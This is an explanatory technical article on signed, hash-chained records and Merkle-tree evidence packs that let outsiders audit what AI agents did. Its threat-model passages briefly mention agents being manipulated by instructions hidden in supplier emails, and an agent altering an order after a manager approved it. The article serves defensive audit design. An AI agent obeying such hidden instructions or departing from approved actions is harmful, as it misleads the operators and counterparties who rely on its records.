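# Evidence packs and Merkle trees for auditable records of AI system actions

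## What an evidence pack is and why ordinary logs are not enough

An evidence pack is a signed bundle of records about what an AI system did. It lets an outsider check those records without taking the word of the organisation that runs the system. Most of the records come from AI agents, which are built on large language models and use software tools to send messages, change databases or pay for things. The pack uses a Merkle tree, a structure that reduces thousands of records to one short value, so that a later change to any record can be detected.

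Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent attempts 5,000 purchases in one day, and the company's software writes 10,000 records, one for each attempt and one for each outcome. Weeks later, a supplier disputes three of the purchases, saying the agent accepted a higher price than the company has paid. The company produces its log, which shows the lower price. But the log is on the company's own server, where an administrator can change a number, and the altered line looks exactly like an original one. The supplier therefore has no reason to believe the log, and even an honest company has no way to prove that it left the log alone.

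Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, objects that the party whose conduct is in question writes the application logs and traces and can change them. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, distinguish observability from auditability. Monitoring products such as LangSmith and Langfuse help a cooperative operator find out why its agent failed. They are designed for cases where one party both produces and reads the records, which makes them unsuitable for an audit when that party has a motive to rewrite those records.

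### The parties and their motives

The operator is the party that runs the AI system and usually also writes and keeps the system's records. It might want to delete the record of an unauthorised purchase, backdate a manager's approval, or log an error for an order that went through. Yamakawa (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)*, lists fabricating such an error among the things an authorised insider could do. An operator can also be an individual. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, considers agents on personal computers, where the user is provider, deployer and overseer at once. With administrator's rights, that user can stop the recording software, alter the stored data and rebuild the whole log, and Zhang's system, PunkGo, has no defence against this.

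The agent's own account of its work is a poor basis for a record because a language model's output is unpredictable, and a hostile instruction hidden in a supplier's email can manipulate the model. Zhang therefore treats the agent as untrusted and has a separate program write the log. Sahu likewise gives the signing key to the software that enforces policy beside the agent, rather than to the agent.

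The verifier is an outsider who checks the evidence, such as an auditor, a regulator, a customer or a court expert. Yamakawa assumes that verifiers carry out the checks correctly. But in the purchasing dispute, the supplier may do the checking, and it has money at stake. It could claim orders that the agent never placed, or announce that a check failed when it passed. The check should therefore be one that anyone else can repeat. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise say that when two organisations disagree about whether an agent had authority to act, a neutral third party should be able to verify the record without trusting either organisation.

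An intruder who takes over the operator's machine is also a threat. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume this intruder can edit, delete, or reorder log entries, or show different histories to different verifiers. A dishonest operator can do all of these from the start.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash function turns a digital document of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, the function used in most of these designs, returns 32 bytes. There are more possible documents than 32-byte strings, so some pairs of documents must share a hash, which is called a collision. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) define a cryptographic hash function as one for which nobody can feasibly find a collision. This property is called collision resistance. For SHA-256, a brute-force search would take about 2^128 attempts.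 If the operator changes one digit of a price, the record's hash changes completely, and the operator cannot write a second record with a more convenient price and the old hash. Bayer and colleagues also point out that a document must exist before its hash can be computed. A company that published a record's hash on Monday therefore cannot have made up the record the following Friday.

A published hash therefore serves as a commitment, a short value that fixes data without showing it. But *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) notes that a hash does not keep guessable data confidential. If the only unknown in a record is a whole-euro price below 1,000, an outsider can hash the record with each possible price and see which result matches the published hash.

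A digital signature ties a record to a key. The signer keeps a private key for producing signatures and gives out a matching public key for checking them. Ralph Merkle's patent *Digital signature system and method based on a conventional encryption function* explains that anyone with the public key can verify who signed a message and that nobody has altered it. The verifier must get the public key, or confirmation of it, from somewhere other than the records. Otherwise a forger could supply both the signature and the matching public key.

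Signatures on separate records do not reveal that one of them has gone missing. A hash chain deals with that by putting into each record the hash of the record before it. If r_n is the content of record n and h_n its hash, then

h_n = H(r_n, h_{n−1})

where H is the hash function. Suppose the operator alters record 4,000. Its hash changes and no longer matches the value inside record 4,001. Correcting record 4,001 breaks the link to 4,002, and so on to the end of the day.

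This is a strong defence against an outsider without the signing key. But the operator has the key, so it can recompute all 6,001 records from number 4,000 onwards and sign them again within seconds, and the new chain will pass every internal check. Sahu acknowledges that his own format has this weakness, and adds that removing the most recent records leaves a shorter chain that is still consistent. Anchoring guards against such changes by lodging a value beforehand with a party or system outside the operator's control, so that the operator cannot take it back.

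With a Merkle tree, one hash can be handed over each day instead of 10,000. Software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. The root commits to every record beneath it. A few hashes from the tree, called an inclusion proof, show that a given record lies under that root. In Zhang's tests with 10,000 log entries, as many as the purchasing agent produces in a day, an inclusion proof took 448 bytes.

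### The definition and its status

Yamakawa defines an evidence pack as a "self-contained, signed package of provenance events" that an operator can submit to a regulator or give to an outside auditor. Provenance events, also called receipts or records, are structured, signed entries that each document one action or decision. The pack holds these records along with their proofs, anchors and public keys, and a manifest that lists the contents. It is not entirely self-contained, because a verifier still has to confirm from an outside source that the keys belong to the operator.

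The definition has no official standing. Yamakawa's text is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that any individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Such drafts lapse after six months, and this one, dated 2 March 2026, expired on 3 September. The draft defines three levels of conformance, Bronze, Silver and Gold, and requires evidence packs only for Silver and Gold. It lists one implementation, a service for lawyers from Yamakawa's own company, AILEX. In March 2026, that service had reached Bronze and was testing some Silver features, but it could not yet anchor records externally or generate evidence packs.

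Condensation means signing and publishing one Merkle root in place of many records, while the records stay in storage. Most sources call this batching, and some use "anchoring" to mean both making the root and depositing it elsewhere. Records cannot be recovered from a root as they could be from a compressed file, so an operator that loses its records is left with a value that proves very little.

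### Earlier work on tamper-evident records

The cryptography is decades old. In *A Certified Digital Signature*, Merkle (1990) published an idea he had conceived in 1977. Bayer and colleagues recount that his hash trees originally served to authenticate a directory of public keys.

*How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addresses how to date a digital file, which unlike paper may show no trace of tampering. In one of its two solutions, a time-stamping service chains the hashes of incoming documents into a list, so that nobody can feasibly insert, replace or delete an entry. A year later, Haber, Stornetta and Dave Bayer replaced the list with trees to cope with "an immense flood of banal transactions", a description that also fits 10,000 purchasing records. The trees condense many unremarkable events into one value worth publishing. They suggested printing a daily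 value in a newspaper, because libraries everywhere would keep copies. The company Surety has used these ideas commercially since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reproduces photographs from 2018 of Haber with the current hash circled in the *New York Times*.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, asked how to protect a log when an attacker captures the machine that keeps it. Their conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes the method. The logging machine shares a secret key with a trusted machine. After each entry, it replaces the key with the key's hash and destroys the old key. An attacker who takes over the machine after entry t finds only the key for entry t + 1. Because the attacker cannot reverse the hash to recover older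 keys, they cannot forge earlier entries. They can still delete entries, but the trusted machine will detect this the next time the two machines communicate. Schneier and Kelsey already mention "mobile computing agents" under the control of a malicious adversary as a possible use.

They assume the logging machine can be trusted until an attacker takes it over. That assumption does not fit the purchasing dispute, where the supplier suspects the company itself. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the logger is never trusted, even though it alone writes and signs the log. Auditors require it to prove that a given event is still in the log and that the current log extends earlier versions without changing them. For a log of 80 million events, a plain hash chain might need an 800 MB trace to prove that one event is present, while their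 tree-based prototype needed 3 KB. Crosby and Wallach also stress that tampering goes undetected if no one ever audits the log, however good the data structure.

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) applies the approach to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Public logs list the certificates so that anyone can audit the authorities that issue them. Merkle trees make each log append-only. If a log has acknowledged a certificate but later cannot prove that the certificate is in the log, the paper counts this as evidence that the log is not working correctly. These logs now protect billions of certificates, according to Zhang, and they are the best evidence that the method works at scale.

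### Agent records in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Zhang wrote that no one had applied such logs to the actions of AI agents. Even if that was true then, it was no longer true by August, when Sahu named seven other Internet-Drafts that specify records of agent actions, most of them signed, chained or both. Sahu claims no novelty in chaining records, signing them or checking them offline, and Bindschaedler and colleagues describe their cryptographic building blocks as standard. The new part is mostly the content of the records: which action the model proposed, which policy check it passed, who approved it and what then changed.

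Signed records of agent actions are in some commercial use, but evidence of real use is thin. Sahu reports that commercial macOS software already writes his records, on individual devices and across company fleets. AILEX runs its service for lawyers with signed and chained records. The other systems are research prototypes. Zhang's PunkGo is a proof of concept that handles about 400 actions a second. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote some 1,500 lines of Python, tested the code on synthetic workloads and on traces from a coding agent, and published the Merkle roots on a test blockchain. Beshane measured a prototype with a single fixed policy on one Apple computer. An earlier paper on the same system had reported results that the released code did not reproduce, and Beshane discarded that design and built a new one. Published performance figures for such systems therefore deserve some caution.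 Yamakawa's draft lists no one who had built a complete pack, with records condensed, anchored and bundled for an outsider.

### An intact record and a true one

A signature shows who made a statement and that it hasn't been changed, but not that it is true. Suppose the purchasing software writes "price accepted: €400" when the agent accepts €480. The software signs the record, chains it, condenses it with the other 9,999 records into a single root and anchors that root in the evening. Every check will pass, both this year and in ten years, even though the recorded price is wrong.

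The designers acknowledge limits on what their records can prove. Beshane writes that a signature proves that a trusted key signed a statement, but not that the model or the policy code ran correctly. Sahu would let an operator claim that nobody has altered a log since it was written, but not that the log contains everything the agent did. Schneier and Kelsey had earlier made the related point that an attacker who controls a machine can make it log anything. Yamakawa's draft has the motto "Verify, Don't Trust", but its threat model assumes the holder of the signing key can be trusted to sign only genuine events. In the purchasing case, that holder is the company, whose word the supplier refuses to take.

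Even so, once the record is anchored, a dishonest company can no longer wait to see which three purchases the supplier disputes and then alter those three lines. It would have had to falsify them on the day, before it knew they would matter, and in a way that agreed with its payments and with whatever the supplier kept. Yamakawa recommends comparing the records with other traces of the same events, such as the log of web requests. If the supplier's order confirmation lists €480 and the company's anchored record lists €400, the mismatch doesn't prove the supplier right, but the company can no longer change its record.

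## Writing and signing each record

The purchasing company's software follows the same steps for every record. It gathers the fields, turns them into bytes, hashes and signs the bytes, and saves the result to disk. It then acknowledges the record by telling the waiting program that the record exists. Later stages cannot repair an error made in these steps, because a Merkle tree and an anchor preserve whatever the software signed.

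### Choosing the fields

Suppose the agent wants to buy a part for €480, and the company's rules require a manager to approve any order above €450. The software writes a record of the attempt, number 3,999, before it sends the order. The record of the outcome, number 4,000, might look like this:

```json
{
  "seq": 4000,
  "outcome_of": 3999,
  "time": "2026-11-16T10:42:07Z",
  "versions": {"model": "buyer-model 4.1", "tool": "order-api 2.3"},
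  "proposed": {"action": "place_order", "item": "A-1107", "price_eur": "480.00"},
  "policy": {"rules": "purchasing-12", "verdict": "needs_approval"},
  "approval": {"by": "manager-07", "decision": "approved"},
  "execution": "executed",
  "effect": {"order_no": "88213", "price_eur": "480.00"},
  "prev_hash": "sha-256:(hash of record 3999)",
  "key_id": "gateway-2026-11",
  "signature": "ed25519:(64-byte signature)"
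}
```

The execution field records that the call to the supplier's ordering system ran, and the effect field records what changed as a result. They are separate because a call can finish without an error even when the supplier's system rejects the order or confirms it at a different price.

Each draft has its own field names, but their design choices overlap. Msebenzi (2026), in *The evidence.\* Family*, an Internet-Draft from July, defines five outcomes: executed, blocked, denied, errored and timed out. Software must record all five, because a log of only successful actions cannot show that a control ever stopped anything. Msebenzi also distinguishes a refusal under an explicit rule from one made by default because the policy produced no decision.

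Human approval is harder to record well. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) gives a sample record for an agent that wants to launch an advertising campaign. The agent's permissions allow the launch, but its owner's rules require a review. The record lists human approval as an obligation, which shows that the launch needed approval but not that anyone gave it. Sahu's test data include a separate approval record, which names the approver, is timestamped 12 seconds after the policy decision and links to the record of that decision by its hash.

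The manager might also approve one order while the agent sends another. To detect this, Msebenzi proposes hashing the request alone, which for a tool call covers the kind of call, the tool's name and the arguments. The approval step computes this hash before the action, and the recording software computes it again afterwards. If the agent has changed the price in between, the two hashes differ. This is only a design so far, and in Msebenzi's own software the field that should point to the earlier approval contains the hash of its own record.

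The model and tool versions in a record are the signer's unverified claims. Msebenzi warns that nobody can determine from such a record which model, prompt or software produced the action. Beshane's prototype likewise commits to the model name and time supplied by the calling program without checking either.

### Turning the fields into bytes

The sample record is in JSON, a text format that can represent the same data as many different byte sequences. Hash functions work on bytes, so two programs can compute different hashes for the same purchase even if neither has altered the data. The mismatch would look like tampering to a verifier.

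| Source of the difference | One program writes | Another program writes |
|---|---|---|
| Key order | `{"item":"A-1107","qty":2}` | `{"qty":2,"item":"A-1107"}` |
| Number format | `480.00` | `480` |
| Missing value | `"approval":null` | no approval field |
| Unicode | é as one character (bytes C3 A9) | e plus a combining accent (bytes 65 CC 81) |

Duplicate keys can also make a record ambiguous. If a record contains `"price":"480.00"` and later `"price":"400.00"`, one program may keep the first value and another the last, so the company and the supplier could read different prices from the same text.

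*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, RFC 8785, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, sets out rules for turning JSON data into one agreed byte sequence, called the canonical form. The RFC is informational rather than an official internet standard. A program removes the spaces between elements, sorts the keys at every level, keeps lists in their original order, writes numbers and strings as JavaScript would, and encodes the result in UTF-8. Duplicate keys are forbidden.

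Numbers need the most care. The scheme treats each one as a 64-bit floating-point value, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. Above 2^53, the format can't represent every whole number, so an order number of 9007199254740993 would become 9007199254740992. Yamakawa therefore recommends writing amounts of money as strings, as the sample record does. Sahu also accepts whole numbers of a small unit such as cents.

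The scheme does not remove every difference in the table. A null approval and an absent one still produce different hashes, and the drafts differ on whether to use null or omit a field. In the first record of a chain, Yamakawa sets the predecessor hash to null, while Sahu leaves the field out. The two forms of é also stay distinct, so every program has to pass text along unchanged. A database that converts accented letters in supplier names without warning would change the hashes. Sorting can also produce different hashes, because Rundgren and colleagues order keys by their UTF-16 encoding and Sahu orders them by Unicode code point. The two orders differ only for unusual keys, such as when one key is an emoji and another is one of certain Hebrew letters, and Sahu advises against key names outside plain ASCII.

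Msebenzi requires a verifier, before computing any hash, to reject duplicate keys and any number that a 64-bit value cannot hold exactly. The accompanying software does most of this but does not yet reject a number whose exponent is too large.

CBOR, the Concise Binary Object Representation, is a binary alternative to JSON whose standard, RFC 8949, includes rules for deterministic encoding. The rules require the shortest form of every integer and length, and keys must be sorted by their encoded bytes. CBOR keeps integers separate from floating-point numbers, so the long order number would keep all its digits. It also stores a 32-byte hash in 34 bytes, while JSON needs 66 to store it in hexadecimal. But designers must still decide whether 480 and 480.0 count as the same value, and CBOR also leaves the two forms of é distinct. Nobody can read the records without a decoder. Kamimura (2026),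 in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, builds on COSE, a signing format for CBOR, while Yamakawa and Msebenzi use canonical JSON. At 10,000 records a day, the space saved hardly matters, and a court expert can open a JSON record in any text editor.

Sahu avoids part of the problem by linking each record to the one before it with a hash of that earlier line exactly as the software wrote it, signature included. A verifier can then check the chain without any canonical form, but still needs one to check a signature. Any program that reformats the log, even by adding a space, breaks the chain. Msebenzi instead hashes the canonical content without the signature, so changing the signature's text encoding doesn't break the chain. Msebenzi points out that two related drafts, one by Farley and a compliance profile of it by Gomes Marques, differ on what the link covers.

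### A contradiction in Yamakawa's draft

Even with canonical encoding, two programs will compute different hashes for the same record if they include different fields. In Yamakawa's format, each record has a security block containing the record's hash and signature, the names of the algorithms used to produce them, and an identifier for the signer. The hash cannot cover itself or a signature made from it, so the software has to remove some fields before hashing.

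In the terminology section, 2.1, Yamakawa removes three fields: the hash, the signature and `sign_algo`, which names the signature algorithm. In section 4.2, Yamakawa removes only the hash and the signature, and states that `sign_algo` stays. For the sample purchase, the two rules leave these security blocks:

```
2.1:  "security":{"hash_algo":"sha-256","signer_id":"gateway-2026-11"}
4.2:  "security":{"hash_algo":"sha-256","sign_algo":"ed25519","signer_id":"gateway-2026-11"}
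```

The second version is 22 bytes longer, so its hash is completely different. If the company's software follows section 4.2 and the supplier's follows section 2.1, the supplier's program will report a wrong hash for all 10,000 records, although nobody has changed them. Because the signature covers the hash, the signatures will also fail if the program checks them against the hashes it computes itself.

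Section 4.2 is the better guide because it gives the formula and explicitly lists the exclusions. The entry in 2.1 refers readers to it, and the change log for the previous revision describes the same two-field rule. Following Section 4.2 is also safer, since changing the algorithm's name then changes the hash. The draft also has a smaller error, as its change log raises the format's version number to 1.4 but the sample record still has 1.3.

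The draft expired in September, and no later revision seems to have appeared. Kamimura describes a framework of the same name in a July 2026 draft but deliberately defines no record format, so that draft does not settle the question. A company that adopts Yamakawa's format should tell verifiers which rule it follows.

Published test records would probably have exposed the contradiction. Sahu prints two sample records with their exact bytes, hashes and signatures. One program produced them and another checked them. Msebenzi offers six test files, including an altered one that every verifier must reject. Neither set yet shows that two independently written signing programs produce identical records from the same event.

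### Recording content or only its hash

The sample record contains the price. It could instead contain only hashes of the details, which would prevent anyone from reading them directly and make every record the same size. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) takes this idea furthest. It mainly covers settings such as clinical trials, where a record's length alone can leak information, because a long record may indicate medical images.

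Kao divides an event E into k aspects, such as its inputs, its outputs and the model version. A function φ_i turns aspect i into bytes, and the software hashes each one and signs the list:

f_i = H(φ_i(E)), ev = (f_0, …, f_{k−1}), σ = Sign(ev)

Kao finds that 8 to 12 fields are enough for most clinical and pharmaceutical work. With twelve 32-byte hashes and a 64-byte signature, every record takes 448 bytes, whether it describes a one-line order or a thousand-page contract. To check a record, a verifier needs the original event. The verifier's program recomputes all the hashes, compares them with the record and then checks the signature.

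Kao proves three properties by showing that anyone who broke one could also find a hash collision or forge a signature. The first, binding, means that one record cannot pass as evidence for two different events. The φ functions must together distinguish any two events, so if one record passed for both, at least one field would have two different inputs with the same hash. An attacker's chance of success is therefore at most k times the chance of finding a collision. The second, tamper detection, means that nobody without the key can produce a valid record of an event the signer never processed. Its bound adds the chance of forging a signature.

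Kao calls the third property non-equivocation, meaning that two different sequences of records cannot end in the same chain hash. This is narrower than the name suggests, because the company could still build two chains with different final hashes and show one to the supplier and the other to an auditor. For chains of unequal length, the proof also assumes, without saying so, that nobody can find an input whose hash is the all-zero value at the start of the chain. No one knows how to find such an input for SHA-256.

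In a test with synthetic events on a 16-core server, Kao's prototype produced about 35,000 records a second on one core and 280,000 on all sixteen. Kao calls this near-linear scaling, though sixteen cores produced only eight times as many records as one. At these speeds, hashing and signing a day's purchasing records takes well under a second. Checking each record took 6.1 microseconds on the processor and 2.5 on a graphics card.

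Records made only of hashes depend on someone keeping the originals. If the company deletes the order details or refuses to produce them, the supplier has a valid signature on 12 hashes but cannot read the price. Prices are also easy to guess, so the software would have to mix a random secret value into each hash to prevent anyone from checking guesses against it. For tool calls, Msebenzi records the tool's name in plain text and hashes its arguments and result. Sahu also prefers hashes to content, because records are shared more widely and kept longer than ordinary logs. For the purchasing agent, the price is the fact most likely to be disputed, so the company should either leave it readable or keep the original order for as long as a dispute could arise.

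### Who holds the signing key

Yamakawa, Msebenzi, Sahu and Beshane all use Ed25519, a signature scheme with 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures. It is deterministic, so signing the same bytes with the same key always produces the same signature. Who holds the private key matters more than the choice of scheme.

If the agent holds it, anyone who manipulates the agent may get a valid signature on a false record.

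Sahu gives the signing key to a gateway, a program that the agent's tool calls must pass through. A manipulated agent can still place a bad order, but the gateway records the order that was sent. An intruder who steals the gateway's key can invent a history or re-sign an edited one from any point. Yamakawa's Gold level requires a hardware security module, a device that signs without releasing its key. The intruder then cannot copy the key, but can still have the device sign false records while they control the gateway. The company always controls the gateway, so the module does not prevent a dishonest company from signing false records.

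Kaul and colleagues require two signatures on each record. The agent signs first, then a separate governance service signs both the record and the agent's signature. A thief with only one of the keys cannot complete a record. The design assumes that nobody has compromised the service's key or the owner's. If the company runs both the agent and the service, it can still sign a false record with both keys. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published any measurements.

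The supplier's ordering system could also sign a confirmation of each order it receives, which the company could not forge with its own keys. A dishonest supplier, or a thief with the supplier's key, could sign confirmations of fake orders, but only for that supplier. The supplier doesn't know about the manager's approval or about purchases that the gateway blocked, so its confirmations can support the company's records but not replace them.

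The signer must publish the public key before signing records with its matching private key, or honest records can't be verified until the key is published. Msebenzi also puts a hash of the public key inside each signed record. The verifier compares this hash with the published key before checking the signature. Without this check, someone who replaced the published key could pass off records signed with the replacement.

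### When a record counts as written

When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory and moves it to the disk a little later. A crash in between destroys the data. If the purchasing software has already sent the order, the supplier has an order that the company has no record of. The software can avoid this by synchronizing, which means waiting until the operating system reports that the data has reached the disk. Beshane's central argument is that a system must either wait for the disk or acknowledge records that a crash can erase, and that no queue or cryptographic proof removes this choice.

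Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, applies a policy to each request, gives the decision the next number, adds a record to the log and returns a signed acknowledgment. The acknowledgment contains `durable=false` in buffered mode, where the program does not wait for the disk, and `durable=true` in the two synchronized modes, where it does. A lock lets in one record at a time, so the numbering has no gaps. If a write fails, the program stops instead of skipping a number. If the same request arrives twice, perhaps because a connection dropped, the program returns the original decision without adding a second record.

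Beshane tested the prototype on an Apple M4 Pro in 720 runs, which covered four modes, three numbers of parallel threads and three prompt sizes, with 20 repetitions of each combination. Every run measured 1,000 requests. With four threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes, the results were:

| Mode | Median delay | Delay at the 99th percentile | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check with no record | 0.94 microseconds | 3.1 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
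| Buffered record | 141.9 microseconds | 238 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Synchronized, data only | 16.0 milliseconds | 34.0 milliseconds | 240 |
| Synchronized, full | 16.0 milliseconds | 29.7 milliseconds | 244 |

Waiting for the disk makes writing a record about 113 times slower, but most of the 16-millisecond delay is time spent in a queue. Each synchronization takes about 4 milliseconds, and the lock makes the other threads wait. The median delay rose from about 4 milliseconds with one thread to 32 with eight, while throughput stayed near 243 requests a second.

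Synchronizing the purchasing agent's 10,000 records would take about 41 seconds over the whole day, or roughly 8 milliseconds per purchase, so the company has no good reason to use buffered mode. A system with thousands of actions a second could not keep up if it synchronized each record separately. It might save several records with one synchronization, but Beshane did not measure this.

The company also has to decide what happens when recording fails. Msebenzi accepts either letting the purchase go ahead and reporting the failure, or withholding the result from the agent. The software must not hide the failure, because a missing record would later look the same as a purchase that never happened.

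Beshane also timed recovery after a restart. Opening and validating a log took 66 milliseconds for 10,000 records and 665 milliseconds for 100,000. Reading and sorting the 100,000 records took another 295 milliseconds. The program discards an incomplete entry at the end of the log, which a crash during a write can leave behind. It does not open a log if a complete entry is damaged or the numbering has a gap.

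The new figures deserve more trust than those in Beshane's earlier paper, which the released code did not reproduce. That paper described a system that generated zero-knowledge proofs in the background while it handled requests. Such proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The code contained only a dummy proof circuit, and Beshane now calls the mismatch "a design failure rather than a documentation defect". For the new version, Beshane fixed the main comparison in advance, ran the conditions in random order, and hashed the source code and raw results so that later changes could be detected. However, the tests left out network traffic, and the policy only matched text patterns.

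The durable flag is only as reliable as the operating system and the disk, which may report that data is safely stored when it is not. The flag also does not protect against an administrator who replaces the whole log with an older copy.

The prototype groups saved records into batches called epochs, separately from handling individual requests, and signs one Merkle root for each epoch. Sealing an epoch of 100 records took 0.116 milliseconds, and sealing one of 100,000 took 97 milliseconds. Checking that a record belongs to an epoch took about 4 microseconds, and checking the epoch's signature took 26 microseconds. Until an epoch is sealed, the operator can drop a record from it without leaving a trace, unless someone outside the company holds the record's signed acknowledgment. If the company sent the supplier the acknowledgment with each order, the supplier could later demand the matching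 record.

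## Condensing many records into one Merkle root

By evening the purchasing company has 10,000 signed records on disk, linked in a chain. Publishing the chain's last hash would commit the company to all of them. But if the supplier asked for proof that record 4,000 belongs to that day, it would have to work through the 6,000 records between that one and the last hash, most of which concern other suppliers. With a Merkle tree, the supplier needs only a few hundred bytes and none of the other records.

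### Building the tree

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the tree that Yamakawa's draft adopts for agent records. Their document, RFC 9162, is an experimental protocol and not an internet standard. In the formulas below, H is SHA-256, ‖ joins two strings of bytes, and MTH stands for Merkle Tree Hash, the RFC's name for the root of a list:

```
MTH()             = H(empty string)
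MTH(r1)           = H(0x00 ‖ r1)
MTH(r1, ..., rn)  = H(0x01 ‖ MTH(r1, ..., rk) ‖ MTH(rk+1, ..., rn))    for n > 1
```

Here k is the largest power of two below n. The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 are prefixes that keep the hash of a record (a leaf) distinct from the hash of two other hashes (an inner node). As pseudocode:

```
function root(records):
    n = number of records
    if n = 0: return H(empty string)
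    if n = 1: return H(0x00 ‖ records[1])
    k = 1
    while 2k < n: k = 2k
    return H(0x01 ‖ root(first k records) ‖ root(remaining n-k records))
```

For seven records, k is 4. The first four records go to the left and the other three to the right, where k is 2 and the seventh record ends up alone:

```
                root
              /      \
         N1234        N567
         /   \        /  \
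      N12     N34   N56   L7
      / \     / \   / \
     L1 L2   L3 L4 L5 L6
```

The software computes the values from the bottom:

```
L1 = H(0x00 ‖ r1), and likewise L2 to L7
N12 = H(0x01 ‖ L1 ‖ L2)
N34 = H(0x01 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)
N56 = H(0x01 ‖ L5 ‖ L6)
N1234 = H(0x01 ‖ N12 ‖ N34)
N567  = H(0x01 ‖ N56 ‖ L7)
root  = H(0x01 ‖ N1234 ‖ N567)
```

That makes 13 hashes for seven records, and 2n − 1 for n records. The purchasing company's tree of 10,000 records needs 19,999. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a report on an open-source recorder for AI agents, gives a time of 1,361 milliseconds for recomputing a root over a million leaves, so a day of purchases should take about 14 milliseconds.

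Another way to build the same tree is to pair neighbouring hashes level by level and move a hash without a partner up unchanged, as happens to L7 above. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) and *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) both use this rule, called promotion. With the same prefixes, promotion and the RFC's recursion give the same root. Crosby and Wallach's history tree gives a different root because it fills the empty places with a special marker and hashes that too, so a verifier must know which construction the operator used.

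### Proving that one record is included

An inclusion proof contains the hashes that a verifier lacks on the way from a record to the root. For the third record, these are L4, N12 and N567. The supplier has the record and the root, and calculates:

```
L3    = H(0x00 ‖ r3)
N34   = H(0x01 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)
N1234 = H(0x01 ‖ N12 ‖ N34)
root  = H(0x01 ‖ N1234 ‖ N567)
```

If the result equals the published root, the third record was in the list. The seventh record sits higher in the tree, so its proof has only two hashes, N56 and N1234:

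```
L7    = H(0x00 ‖ r7)
N567  = H(0x01 ‖ N56 ‖ L7)
root  = H(0x01 ‖ N1234 ‖ N567)
```

The order of the two inputs matters at each step. In the Confidential Consortium Framework, Microsoft's software for shared ledgers, the proof itself marks each hash as left or right, as Howard, Alder and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Consortium Framework*, show. Laurie and colleagues instead let the verifier work out the sides from the record's position i and the number of records n. They write this as a loop, and the following recursion is equivalent:

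```
function root_from_proof(leaf, i, n, proof):      # 1 <= i <= n
    if n = 1:
        if proof is not empty: fail
        return leaf
    if proof is empty: fail
    k = largest power of two below n
    s = remove the last hash from proof
    if i <= k: return H(0x01 ‖ root_from_proof(leaf, i, k, proof) ‖ s)
    else:      return H(0x01 ‖ s ‖ root_from_proof(leaf, i-k, n-k, proof))
```

The verifier needs a trustworthy value of n. In the tree of seven, both hashes in the last record's proof go on the left, as they do for the last record in a tree of four. An operator that published the root without a count could therefore present record 7 as the last of four, and the proof would pass. A certificate log prevents this by signing the tree size together with the root.

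In a tree of 10,000 records, k is 8,192. The proof for each of the first 8,192 records has 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, the size Zhang measured. The proof for each of the last 16 records has only eight. For 100,000 records, the longest proof has 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, because each doubling of the number of records adds one hash. A proof written as hexadecimal text takes about twice as much space.

Attempt 3,999 and outcome 4,000 are neighbours under the same inner node. A supplier who receives both records can compute that node directly and needs only the 13 hashes above it.

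### Why an altered record does not fit

If the company has published the root and later wants record 3 to show €400 instead of €480, it needs a proof that leads from the false record to the same root. We can compare the true and false calculations starting at the root, which is the same in both. If the inputs to that last hash differ, the company has found a collision. If they are the same, both calculations contain the same N1234, and the comparison moves down a level. At the bottom, the inputs are the true record and the false one, which differ, so there must be a collision somewhere on the path.

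The difficulty of replacing a record without changing the root depends on when the company decides to cheat. If the root is already public, the company has to find a different input with the same hash as the original, called a second preimage. For SHA-256, a brute-force search for one takes about 2^256 attempts. If the company plans ahead, it can prepare many versions of both the original and the replacement before it computes the root, then look for one of each that share a hash. That takes about 2^128 attempts, which is still infeasible.

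A Merkle tree has position binding if nobody can prove two different values for the same place in the tree. Using a collision-resistant hash at every level is sufficient for this, but not necessary. *The Billion Dollar Merkle Tree* (Coratger, Khovratovich and colleagues, 2026) proves that a widely used tree has position binding even though its inner function is not collision-resistant. The proof relies on the software hashing the data before placing it in the leaves.

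The comparison above assumes that both calculations have the same number of steps. The prefixes handle the case where they don't. Without them, N34 would be H(L3 ‖ L4), and the leaf hash of any record r would be H(r). Anyone could present the 64 bytes L3 ‖ L4 as a record and supply N12 and N567 as the proof. The calculation would reach the true root, although the company never wrote such a record and nobody found a collision. With the prefixes, the input for a leaf begins with 0x00 and the input for an inner node with 0x01, so the two always differ, and passing one off as the other again requires a collision.

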